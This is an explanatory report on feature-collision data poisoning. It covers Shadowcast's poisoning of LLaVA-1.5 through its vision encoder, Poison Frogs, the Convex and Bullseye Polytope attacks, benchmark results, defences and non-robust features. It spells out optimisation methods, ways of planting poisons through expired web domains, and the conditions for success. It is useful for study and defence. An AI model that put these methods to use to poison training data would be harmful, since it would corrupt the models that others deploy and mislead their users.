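# Feature-collision image perturbations in the poisoning of multimodal models

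## Background: captioned images, encoders and poisoned training data

A feature-collision poison is a training image that looks ordinary to people but that a machine-learning model represents as a picture of something else. For example, an attacker might start with a photograph of a car's low-fuel light, captioned to say that the fuel is low and the driver should refill. The attacker then changes the photograph's colour values by amounts too small to notice, so a person checking the image and caption would accept them. The changes alter the output of the model's vision encoder, the part that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Images with similar content normally get similar features, but the altered photograph gets nearly the same features as a photograph of a check-engine light.

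*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) mixed pairs of this kind, none with a false caption, into the training data of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model (VLM). A VLM joins a language model to a vision encoder so that it can answer in text about images. After training on enough of the poisoned pairs, LLaVA-1.5 answered questions about unaltered images of real check-engine lights by saying that the fuel was low and the car needed refuelling soon.

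### From pixels to words

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels, so each picture consists of 338,688 numbers. Its encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar features. CLIP divides the picture into a grid of 24 by 24 squares and, as *Imp* (2024) describes, produces a separate feature list for each, 576 in all.

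Each list holds 1,024 numbers. A language model also represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, but a longer one, so a small network called the projector (or connector, or merger) converts each image list into one the language model can use. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA that *OnceSelect* (2026) trains, the projector turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096. The converted vectors then go into the language model's context like those of any other token. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same step in Qwen 2.5 VL, a Chinese open model.

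*CoVFT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the whole chain as three equations. The encoder V maps an image I to features, z = V(I). The projector P converts them, z̃ = P(z). The language model L processes the converted features together with the text, h = L([z̃, text]).

The image I appears only in the first of those lines. The language model never receives pixels, so two pictures with the same features are identical inputs to it, however different they look to a person. Some real models are slightly more complex, however. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes a design that passes the encoder's usual output to the language model and also adds features from three levels inside the encoder to the language model's first three layers. An attacker who matched only the encoder's final output would presumably leave differences at the other levels.

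### What training changes and what it leaves alone

Visual instruction tuning means fine-tuning a VLM on images paired with questions or instructions and good answers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the paper behind the first LLaVA, which they trained in two stages. They first trained only the projector, on 595,000 captioned images. They then trained the projector and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote those examples from the images' captions and object positions. The encoder stayed frozen in both stages, so its weights did not change.

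Each training step adjusts the weights to make the supplied answer slightly more probable, given the image features and the question. With the encoder frozen, training changes only the mapping from features to words. A poison that pairs check-engine features with fuel-light text therefore changes what the model writes in response to check-engine features, whatever image they come from.

Freezing also helps the attacker in a more practical way. Popular encoders are public downloads, so anyone can compute a picture's features before the victim starts training, and a frozen encoder will produce the same features during training. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, made this point about image classifiers, writing that feature collision suits the case where a developer freezes a standard pre-trained network and trains only a small part on top. The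 survey also reports that the method becomes brittle when the attacker does not know the victim's architecture and training settings.

Developers disagree about whether to freeze the encoder during instruction tuning. According to Zhou and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP freeze it, while InternVL and Qwen-VL train it along with everything else. Zhou and colleagues compared the existing options in the LLaVA set-up on 12 benchmarks and found that training the encoder did not consistently beat freezing it. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) also describes the evidence for such models as mixed, but training the encoder greatly helped its own model, which produces features for search and comparison.

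Whether the encoder is frozen also depends on who is training the model. Qwen froze the encoder of Qwen3-VL only for a first alignment stage, then trained all the parts on roughly two trillion tokens. But outsiders who adapt the finished model may well freeze the encoder again. *Read Before You Use* (2026), for example, fine-tunes Qwen3-VL with both encoder and merger frozen, partly to save computation. A poison made for that kind of adaptation can target a fixed encoder, even though Qwen trained the encoder when building the model.

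### How outsiders' images enter a training set

Goldblum and colleagues distinguish passive routes, in which an attacker puts altered pictures on the web and waits for a crawler to collect them, from active routes, in which the attacker sends them directly to someone who accepts contributions.

An attacker taking the passive route cannot know which web pages a crawler will pick. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a way around this. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one controls what later users download from it. The paper calculates that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, and that $1,000 would have bought control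 of between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets examined.

The new owner of an expired domain cannot change the captions, which are stored in the published list. This is not a major obstacle to a feature-collision attack, which needs truthful captions anyway. The attacker can look for expired domains whose images already have suitable ones. Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each image so that a swapped file fails the check, and six of the ten datasets adopted this. A hash does not protect against an image that was already poisoned when the maintainer first indexed it. As of 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

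Fine-tuning datasets are smaller and usually curated more carefully, but outsiders contribute to them too. *DPOison-VL* (2026) considers preference training, in which developers train a model on pairs of outputs with one marked as better, and points to externally contributed samples as the way attackers can introduce poisoned data.

### Clean labels, false labels and attacks at the moment of use

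An attacker can teach a model that check-engine lights mean low fuel by captioning a photograph of a check-engine light "low fuel light". This is a mismatched-label (or dirty-label) poison, a harmful training example whose label or caption is visibly wrong. It is much easier to make than a feature-collision poison because the unaltered photograph already has the features of a check-engine light. A clean-label poison is a harmful example whose label or caption looks correct to a human reader. Feature collision is meant to achieve the effect of the false caption without the visible mismatch.

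The extra work of making a poison clean-label is therefore useful only where people inspect the data. Carlini and colleagues observe that attacks on uncurated web data do not need to be stealthy, since nobody inspects billions of pairs. Xu and colleagues accept this for pretraining but argue that stealth matters for fine-tuning sets, which are of higher quality and so more likely to have had a human reader. Both can be right because they are describing different datasets. The words "to a human reader" matter in the definition because an automatic filter that compares image features with the caption might flag a clean-label poison as readily as a mislabelled picture, provided that it uses an encoder similar to the one the attacker designed the poison for.

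*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the terminology of the US standards agency NIST, instead defines a clean-label attacker as one who does not control the labels. The two definitions usually agree, but someone who buys an expired domain can replace an image with one that plainly contradicts its caption, despite having no control over the caption. In this report, "clean-label" means that a reader would find the caption consistent with the image.

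Vassilev and colleagues also separate poisoning, which happens during training, from evasion, which happens once a model is in use. In an evasion attack the attacker alters the very image that the model is about to process, say a photograph of a stop sign, so that the model misreads it. The weights stay as they were, and the next photograph gets a normal answer. A poisoner alters training images and then has to do nothing more. The driver who later photographs a dashboard supplies a perfectly clean picture and gets a wrong answer, and so does the next driver. (Backdoor attacks need both steps, a pattern planted in the training data and the same pattern added to the picture at the moment of use.)

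### The collision objective

Whatever the model, the attacker's problem has the same general form:

minimise ‖F(x) − F(t)‖, subject to |xᵢ − bᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

Here b is the base image (the low-fuel light), which the poison has to look like and which its caption describes. The target image t (the check-engine light) is the one whose features the poison imitates. The poison is x, and F is the vision encoder, so F(x) and F(t) are two lists of features. The double bars stand for ordinary distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the lists. A distance of zero would mean that the two images have identical features.

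The second half of the line keeps x looking like b. The pixel budget, ε, is the most that any one colour value may change, and it is often 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of the full range. It limits the size of each change but not the number of changes, so the attacker can alter all 338,688 colour values of a LLaVA input image at once.

The formula includes neither the caption nor the language model, so the attacker needs access only to the encoder. It also omits the training run, which is a real weakness because the attacker wants a model that gives a certain answer after training. Goldblum and colleagues set out the full problem, including training, as two nested optimisations. Evaluating each candidate set of poisons then requires simulating a training run, which takes a great deal of compute. Matching features is a shortcut that assumes a poison with the right features will have the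 intended effect on the trained model. A training method can break that assumption even when the match is excellent.

To solve the problem, attackers mostly use projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it for evasion, where the aim is to increase a classifier's error. For a collision, the aim is to reduce the distance between the base image's features and the target's, but the steps are otherwise the same. The attacker starts from the base image and computes the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each colour value to bring the features closer to the target's. The attacker then moves every value a small step in that direction and clips any value outside its budget to the nearest permitted one. With a budget of 8, a colour value that began at 120 must stay between 112 and 128, so a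 step to 129 is clipped to 128. The attacker repeats the process until the distance stops falling.

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) justifies taking many small steps on the grounds that they find much better solutions than a single large one. The method is not guaranteed to find the best solution. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images and kept arriving at nearly the same error, which suggests that a better solution, if one exists, is hard to find this way. However, they tested small classifiers and used a different objective.

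### A toy case with two numbers

Suppose an encoder gives just two features, the first high for fuel-pump symbols and the second high for engine outlines. The base image has features (1, 0) and the target has (0, 1), so they are about 1.41 apart. After projected gradient descent, the poison still looks like the base but has features (0.05, 0.95). It is now 0.07 from the target, a twentieth of the original distance.

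Suppose the rest of the model is a weighted sum that scores how strongly it favours the answer "low fuel". Before poisoning, the weights are 1 and 0, so the base correctly scores 1 and the target 0. The poison scores only 0.05, but its caption reads "low fuel", so training pushes its score towards 1. The first weight has to stay at 1 to keep ordinary fuel lights right, so the second must also rise to 1, which gives the poison a score of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1 = 1. A real check-engine light at (0, 1) then scores 1 as well, and so does a different photograph of one at (0.1, 0.9), which the attacker never had.

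Correctly captioned check-engine lights in the same training set would pull the second weight back towards 0. It would settle somewhere in between, depending on how many examples were on each side, which is why the number of poisons matters. The toy case also depends on the encoder staying fixed. If training moved the poison's features back to, say, (0.9, 0.1), its caption would teach the model almost nothing false.

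### How researchers score an attack

The attack success rate is the share of unaltered test images on which the poisoned model gives the attacker's answer. The poison rate is the number of poisoned examples relative to the size of the training set. Some papers divide by the clean examples alone and others by the total, so their rates may not be directly comparable.

Researchers often report computed scores of how similar the poison image is to the base image. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures the average squared pixel error relative to the largest possible pixel value, in decibels, and is higher for more similar images. SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of the two images, and equals 1 when they are identical. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a trained network and measures how far apart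 their internal features are, so it is lower for more similar images.

The pixel budget sets a minimum PSNR. If every colour value moved by the full 8 steps, the PSNR would be about 30 decibels, and no image within the budget can score lower. Experiments with people are needed to determine whether they would notice a change at 30 decibels, or at any value of the other two scores.

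## Poison Frogs: feature collision in image classifiers

Researchers first developed feature collision to attack image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list instead of writing text. A classifier's last layer scores each label with a weighted sum of the image's features, and the earlier layers act as the encoder. This structure lets researchers see exactly how a poison changes the model.

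*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) describes an attack that aims to make a classifier give one chosen image a particular wrong label. The classifier sees this target image only after training, and the attacker cannot alter it. The attacker can only add images to the training set, and someone else labels those images honestly.

These restrictions fit some real situations. A retailer that wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails cannot edit those emails, but can send its own messages to people whose inboxes feed the filter's training set. A person walking past a staffed security desk cannot wear strange accessories to confuse a face-recognition camera. The attack also has to leave the classifier accurate on other inputs, since a developer would notice a general fall in accuracy.

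Shafahi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the network and its weights but not the training data. They thought this reasonable because many developers start from the same few public networks.

### A penalty instead of a limit

To make a poison x from a base image b and a target image t, they solved this problem:

minimise ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features that the network computes just before its last layer. The first term is small when the poison's features are close to the target's, and the second is small when the poison's pixels are close to the base image's. The number β sets the weight of the second term.

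A penalty, unlike a pixel budget, sets no limit on how much the image can change. A large change is acceptable if it brings the image's features close enough to the target's, so whether the poison looks clean depends on β and on how hard the collision is to achieve.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. The forward step ignores appearance and moves the colour values a little in the direction that reduces the feature distance:

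x̂ = x − λ∇‖f(x) − f(t)‖²

where λ is the step size and ∇ stands for the gradient. The backward step then pulls the result towards the base image by taking a weighted average of the two:

x = (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ)

Suppose λβ is 0.25, so that the average is 80% x̂ and 20% base image. If a colour value is 120 in the base image and the forward step moves it to 130, the backward step returns it to 128. If the forward step moves it to 160, the backward step returns it to 152. The pull grows with the distance from the base image, but it sets no hard limit on how far a value can move. The algorithm repeats both steps until the features are close enough or it reaches a set number of rounds.

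Small pixel changes can move the features surprisingly far. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to the complexity of f, and later work on non-robust features explained it more fully.

### One poison against a frozen network

The first experiment in "Poison Frogs" used InceptionV3, a network already trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. The researchers froze every layer except the last, which they trained to tell dogs from fish using 900 photographs of each. They then attacked each of the 1,099 test photographs separately. To attack a fish photograph, for example, they altered one dog photograph until its features nearly matched the fish's and added it to the training set with its correct label, "dog". They then retrained the last layer from random starting weights and checked how the classifier now labeled the fish.

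All 1,099 attacks succeeded, each with a single poison image. The classifier's median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%. Test accuracy, which had been 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and by 0.4 in the worst case, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

Koh and Liang (2017) had earlier attacked the same task in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They estimated how a small change to one training image would change the classifier's error on a given test image, then altered the training image in the direction that would increase that error most. Altering one training image flipped the classifier's answer on 335 of 591 test images (57%). Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

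The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier method, however. Koh and Liang allowed only changes so small that the altered picture would round to the same 8-bit image, so no colour value moved by even one full step out of 255. Shafahi and colleagues repeated their experiment with a hard limit in place of the penalty, and every attack again succeeded, but their limit was two steps. Two steps is still far below what anyone is likely to notice, so the result shows that one nearly invisible change can be enough, but it is weaker evidence that feature collision is the better method.

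The attack works by tilting the boundary between labels in the classifier's last layer. With two labels, this boundary is flat and divides the feature space into a dog side and a fish side. The poison has the features of a fish but is labeled "dog". To fit that label, training has to tilt the boundary until the poison is on the dog side, and the target ends up there too because its features are close to the poison's. Shafahi and colleagues measured the tilt by comparing the last layer's weights after clean and poisoned training. It averaged 23 degrees and occurred mostly during the first pass through the training data.

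A single image could tilt the boundary this far because the last layer had more weights than training images to fit. InceptionV3 gives 2,048 features, so the layer had 2,048 weights, but there were only 1,801 training images, including the poison. Fitting them is like solving 1,801 equations with 2,048 unknowns, so unless two images are duplicates, many solutions fit every image exactly. Training could therefore give the poison its label without misclassifying any real fish in the training set. With fewer weights, the fish near the poison would have limited how far the boundary tilted. The target had no such influence because it was not in the training set.

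Shafahi and colleagues attributed the 100% success rate here to this surplus of weights, and warned that such a rate is not generally possible. When they added cats as a third class, the attack still succeeded on all 100 targets they tried, because each extra class brings another 2,048 weights.

### When training changes every layer

Training changed the whole network in the second set of experiments. These used a small version of AlexNet, an older network design, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 images (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes. The target was an aeroplane and the base image was a frog, which gave the paper its title.

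One poison frog was no longer enough to make the classifier mislabel the aeroplane. Before retraining, the frog's features overlapped with the aeroplane's, so the collision had worked. After retraining, the frog's features were back among those of other frogs, and the aeroplane's were still among those of other aeroplanes. The decision boundary in the last layer had rotated by only a fraction of a degree.

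When training can change every layer, the network can fit a frog image that has aeroplane features either by moving the boundary or by changing the early layers so that the image gets frog features again. Here, the early layers changed. The collision had worked because those layers gave a lot of weight to a faint pattern of pixel changes, and training on the altered frog with its correct label corrected this flaw.

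This is close to a standard defence called adversarial training, in which developers train a network on altered images with correct labels so that such alterations stop working. A single clean-label poison in effect helps defend a network that is training all its layers, but a frozen encoder gains no such protection because its weights do not change.

### Many frogs and a faint aeroplane

To get around the repair, Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image, and blended a faint copy of the target into every one. They called this copy a watermark, though its purpose has nothing to do with marking ownership. If γ is the opacity of the overlay, the blended base image is

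γt + (1 − γ)b

The early layers can learn to ignore a fragile pattern of pixel changes, but the overlay makes this repair harder because it puts some of the target's actual shapes and colours into each poison. Using many different base images also prevents the network from learning one simple distinction between the target and the poisons. Training still pushes all the poisons back towards the frogs, but the aeroplane's features now move with them. The target is therefore mislabelled because it crosses a boundary that stays in place, whereas in the frozen network the boundary rotated past the target.

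With 50 poisons and an overlay of 30% opacity, the attack made the classifier label a bird as a dog in about 60% of attempts. The success rate rose with the number of poisons and fell when the overlay was fainter. Each of these rates came from only 30 attempts, so the 60% figure could easily be off by ten points or more. When the goal was to have aeroplanes classified as frogs, the attack succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen targets and on 70% of the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network had classified correctly but with least confidence. Those 50 lie far from other aeroplanes in feature space, so fewer training examples of their own class counteract the poisons.

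Shafahi and colleagues then removed one component at a time while attacking a particular aeroplane. The attack failed without the overlay, without the feature collision, and when all 50 poisons were made from the same frog picture. The last failure fits the explanation above, since a developer would use 50 altered versions of one picture for adversarial training.

The overlay makes the alteration easier to see. If a colour value is 120 in the frog and 220 in the aeroplane, a 30% overlay changes it to 150, a change of 30 steps, whereas a typical pixel budget allows 8. The penalty does not include this change, because the blended picture replaces b in the formula and the algorithm measures only further changes from that picture.

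Shafahi and colleagues judged that 30% overlays are often hard to recognise in CIFAR-10 pictures and that an unsuspecting labeller would almost certainly still write "frog". At 50% they found the overlay noticeable. They also conceded that the aeroplane-and-frog poisons did not always look clean, and that the bird-and-dog ones looked better. All of this was their own judgement of very small pictures, and it depended on the labeller not knowing the target and not seeing the poisons side by side. (Fifty frogs with the same ghostly aeroplane would presumably look odd in a row.)

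### Surrounding the target

Even when the encoder is frozen, feature collision also has the weakness that the attacker must know which encoder is used. Two networks trained on the same photographs generally produce different features, so a poison that closely matches the target's features in one network may not do so in another.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, tried the obvious fix of making each poison collide with the target in many networks at once. One small change to an image then had to match the target on every feature in every network, and the optimiser often made the target visible in the poison. When the target was a fish and the base images were hooks, one poison showed the fish's tail and another showed nearly the whole fish.

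Their alternative, which they named Convex Polytope, does not require any single poison to match the target. It uses several poisons whose features surround the target's. In symbols, the attacker looks for poisons x₁ to xₖ and weights c₁ to cₖ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, such that

f(t) = c₁f(x₁) + c₂f(x₂) + … + cₖf(xₖ)

The target's features are then a weighted average of the poisons' features. The set of all such averages is a convex polytope, a solid shape with the poisons' features at its corners.

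The advantage comes from the last layer being a linear classifier, which gives the average of several points the average of their scores. Suppose two poisons are labelled "ship", and the layer's score for "ship" exceeds its score for "frog" by 3 on one and by 1 on the other. For a target halfway between them, the "ship" score is then higher by 2. No choice of weights can classify both poisons as "ship" and the point halfway between them as "frog". Zhu and colleagues proved this for any number of poisons. They also proved that if the target is outside the shape formed by the poisons, some linear classifier will label all the poisons "ship" and the target something else.

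The poisons can therefore be far from the target, as long as they are on different sides of it. Each image then needs smaller changes, and the attack tolerates more error when the victim's encoder differs from the attacker's.

In the main test, Zhu and colleagues altered five ship pictures so that a classifier fine-tuned on 500 images would call a given frog a ship. They designed the poisons on 18 networks of six types and tried them on eight others, including two of new types. With the encoder frozen, plain feature collision never had a success rate above 50% on any of the eight, while Convex Polytope's was close to 50% or higher on most. The poisons were not subtle, since each colour value could change by up to 25.5 steps. When the victim trained every layer, the attack almost never worked until Zhu and colleagues made the poisons surround the target at several depths of the network, not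 only at the end. It then succeeded more than 60% of the time on network types used in the design, but transferred poorly to GoogLeNet, whose design was less like the others.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, found a flaw in this method. Once the target is just inside the shape, the formula is satisfied and moving it further in gains nothing. The target therefore tends to end up near the edge, where a slight difference between two encoders can put it outside. Their version sets every weight to 1/k, so that the plain average of the poisons' features has to match the target's:

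f(t) ≈ (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₖ)) / k

Bullseye Polytope places the target at the centre of the poisons in feature space. Compared with Convex Polytope, it raised the average success rate by 7.44 percentage points with a frozen encoder and by 26.75 points when the victim trained every layer. It was also much faster, because it skips the slow search for how much weight to give each poison. With a frozen encoder, making five poisons took 47 minutes instead of 1,002.

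Fixing the weights, whatever their values, might have produced part of the gain. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this with nine uneven sets of fixed weights. The more even sets generally did better, which supports their explanation about the centre.

They also tried replacing the target's features with the average over several photographs of the same car, taken from different angles. The attack then worked on 49.56% of photographs from angles they had not used, more than 16 points better than when they aimed at one photograph, with no extra poisons. This is a step towards the kind of attack that matters for VLMs, where the attacker wants to affect every picture of a check-engine light, not just one.

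Most failures occurred because the fine-tuning set contained real frogs whose features were very close to the target's, which kept the target on the frog side. A defence called Deep k-NN also relies on these nearby real examples. It deletes a training image when its label disagrees with the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space, so it removes a poison labelled as a ship if most of its neighbours are frogs. Against five poisons, the defence stopped Bullseye Polytope completely, but it deleted about 26 of the 500 training images, 21 of which were not poisons. The defence fails when the poisons outnumber the real examples of the target's class, because a poison's nearest neighbours are then mostly other poisons.

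Defenders can do better if they have already identified a few poisons. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compares each training image with a small set that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, this limited the success rate of feature collision and Bullseye Polytope attacks to at most 5% while discarding less than 2% of the data. However, the first verified poisons are hard to obtain.

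### What happened under common test conditions

By 2020 several papers had reported high success rates, but each had used its own networks, training methods and limits on visible change. Convex Polytope had beaten feature collision, but Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues pointed out in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) that nobody had compared the two on equal terms. They first reproduced each attack's original test as closely as they could, but with randomly chosen images and classes, and then changed one condition at a time.

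Their version of the 50-poison frog attack succeeded 92% of the time, better than the roughly 60% in the original paper. Most of the changes then reduced it drastically:

| Condition changed | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (rebuilt original test) | 92% | 88% |
| Standard training, with random crops and flips | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18, a more modern network, as victim | 4% | 88% (already in use) |
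| Pixel budget of 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Encoder pre-trained on separate data | 16% | 100% |
| Victim's type of network unknown to attacker | 4% | 16% |
| Target image mirrored left to right | 7% | 40% |

The paper's main text gives 19%, not 12%, for Convex Polytope under standard training. Each figure is based on 100 attempts, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance, but a drop from 92% to 4% is too large to explain that way.

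The pixel-budget result suggests that much of the original success depended on changes people could see. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat that the penalty form made unrecognisable and a very noisy aeroplane from Convex Polytope. Aghakhani and colleagues later acknowledged noticeable noise in their own poisons. Tightening the budget modestly reduced the success rate of their attack, Bullseye Polytope, from 42.5% at the much looser limit they had used elsewhere to 33% at close to 8 steps.

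Mirroring the target image defeated most feature-collision attacks, even though a person would hardly notice the change. An attack that works only on one exact file is of little use against a camera, which will never take quite the same picture twice.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then ran the same tests on all the attacks, always with a pixel budget of 8. In the main test, the victim trains a new last layer on a frozen ResNet-18, using 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisons. They ran similar tests on TinyImageNet, which has more classes and larger images.

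| Test | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, frozen encoder known to attacker | 22% | 33% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, frozen encoder unknown | 7% | 7% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10, whole network trained from scratch | 1.3% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| TinyImageNet, frozen encoder known | 49% | 14% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet, frozen encoder unknown | 2% | 1% | 10.5% |
| TinyImageNet, whole network trained from scratch | 4% | 0% | 44% |

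Knowing the victim's encoder affected attack success more than almost any other factor. Bullseye Polytope's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 85% to 8.5% when the victim used a different network, despite the work on making poisons transfer. Earlier tests had let the attacker design poisons on a dozen or more networks, whereas the benchmark supplied only one. An attacker targeting a VLM built on a frozen public encoder has the advantage of knowing the encoder.

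When the victim trained a network from scratch, all three attacks did very badly on CIFAR-10. Gradient matching, which alters poisons so that training on them moves the weights in the direction the attacker wants, reached 26% in the same setting. Bullseye Polytope's 44% on TinyImageNet is an odd exception, since Aghakhani and colleagues had not designed it for training from scratch.

Even in the favourable case, feature collision's 22% success rate is far below its perfect score on dogs and fish. A surplus of weights cannot explain the difference, because this model has one too. ResNet-18 gives 512 features, so a last layer for ten classes has 5,120 weights, more than twice the number of training images. Training could fit the poisons, but that helps the attacker only if the target is close enough to share their label. Image size probably matters. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 colour values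 to adjust, against hundreds of thousands in an ordinary photograph, and Shafahi and colleagues had already noticed that their algorithm needed fewer rounds when the base image had a higher resolution. If this is right, the benchmark understates the danger to models that take large images.

Increasing the number of poisons from 25 to 100 also raised feature collision's success rate from 22% to 59%. With 250 poisons it reached 93% and overtook Convex Polytope, which reached 49%. But each class had only 250 training images, so the attacker would have had to replace all of them. To estimate how many images an attacker might realistically control, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted where the first 100 results came from. The largest single source for each class supplied between 5 and 14 of them.

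The poison rate is a poor guide to how strong an attack is. With the rate fixed at 1%, feature collision's success rate rose from 46% with 5 poisons in 500 images to 78% with 500 in 50,000, while Convex Polytope's fell from 100% to 26%. Two papers that both report poisoning 1% of the data may therefore describe quite different levels of threat.

These figures are also averages over targets that vary greatly in difficulty. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, trained clean networks many times and recorded how consistently they classified each test image correctly during training. They then used the benchmark's frozen-encoder setting to attack the images with the most consistent results (hard targets) and the least consistent (easy targets). Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of the hard targets and 28.4% of the easy ones, and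 Bullseye Polytope on 49.8% and 94.7%. An attacker who can choose among many targets can therefore expect to do better than the benchmark averages, while one who needs a typical, clear picture misclassified will usually do worse.

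## The non-robust features experiments: why tiny changes can move an image's features

Feature collision is possible partly because an image contains a very large number of values.

### Adding up many small changes

The simplest feature is a weighted sum of an image's colour values, here rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A 336 by 336 image has n = 338,688 colour values. Suppose that the weights are all the same size, some positive and some negative, and that their squares add up to 1. Each weight then has a size of 1/√n, or about 0.0017.

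With a pixel budget of 8/255, an attacker can raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one. All the changes then push the feature in the same direction, and the total shift is

n × ε × 1/√n = ε√n ≈ 0.0314 × 582 ≈ 18.3

If the attacker instead raises or lowers each value by coin toss, the effects on the feature mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and a typical shift is ε, or about 0.03. Both altered images differ from the original by 8 steps at every value, but the aligned change moves the feature nearly 600 times as far as a typical random one.

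Whether a shift of 18.3 is large depends on how much the feature varies between ordinary pictures. If all the weights were positive, the feature would measure overall brightness, and the aligned change would make the picture 8 steps brighter, which is small compared with the difference between a beach and a cellar. But if the positive and negative weights form a fine, noise-like pattern, they nearly cancel on most pictures, so the feature normally varies little and a shift of 18.3 may be far outside its usual range. The attacker therefore gains most from patterns that are faint in ordinary images but strongly influence the encoder.

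The possible shift also grows with the size of the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 values, the same calculation gives 1.7. This fits the suspicion that benchmarks on small images understate what an attacker can do with larger ones.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this argument about adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a model answer wrongly. If each of n input values changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have an average size of m, the output shifts by εmn. This shift grows with the number of values even if no single change gets larger. The paper tested a one-step attack based on this idea against a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though the attack could change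 each value by a quarter of its range, far more than the typical limit on pixel changes.

Training on random noise barely protected networks against such attacks. Networks trained on noisy digits still got 86% to 90% of the attacked digits wrong, about as many as a network without this training. A network trained on attacked digits got 17.9% wrong. Random noise almost never lines up with the weights, so training on it does little to prepare the network for changes that do.

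### What the linear picture leaves out

In a real encoder, unlike a weighted sum, the effect of changing one colour value depends on the others. The best direction therefore changes as the attacker alters the image, which is one reason attackers take many small steps. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation by following a network's output along straight lines from an image. Contrary to that explanation, the output's slope changed more often on the way to an adversarial example than in a random direction.

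A collision also has to move many features at once. An attacker who wanted to match all of CLIP's 576 lists of 1,024 numbers (589,824 in total) could adjust only 338,688 colour values, each within a narrow range. The calculation shows that small changes can have large effects, but it does not guarantee that an attacker can reach a particular target.

Nor does it explain why an encoder would give so much weight to faint patterns in the first place.

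### Useful patterns that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks rely on these patterns because the patterns help to classify ordinary pictures. People do not use them, but training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label.

In their definition, a feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, so each number in an encoder's output counts as one. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 for dogs and y = −1 for cats. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

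E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E stands for the average over images. It is robust if this average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature, in the sense that matters here, passes the first test and fails the second.

For example, suppose a feature averages 0.5 on dogs and −0.5 on cats, which gives it a usefulness of 0.5. If the attacker can shift it by at most 0.1, its usefulness falls only to 0.4, so the feature is robust. If the attacker can shift it by 2, its usefulness falls to −1.5, so on average it indicates the wrong class.

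Ordinary training measures accuracy only on unaltered images, so it does not reward robust features over non-robust ones. Non-robust features occur in everyday photographs, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports them in medical images too.

### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

To test whether non-robust features are useful by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could help. They first trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they then chose a new class, used projected gradient descent to alter the picture slightly until the classifier predicted that class, and changed the label to match. Spread evenly over the picture, the total change would have been about 2.3 steps out of 255 per colour value.

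To a person, the resulting dataset looks full of mistakes, such as a clear picture of a dog labelled "cat". Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, then tested it on ordinary pictures with their true labels. If the alterations were just noise that happened to fool the first classifier, the new network should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

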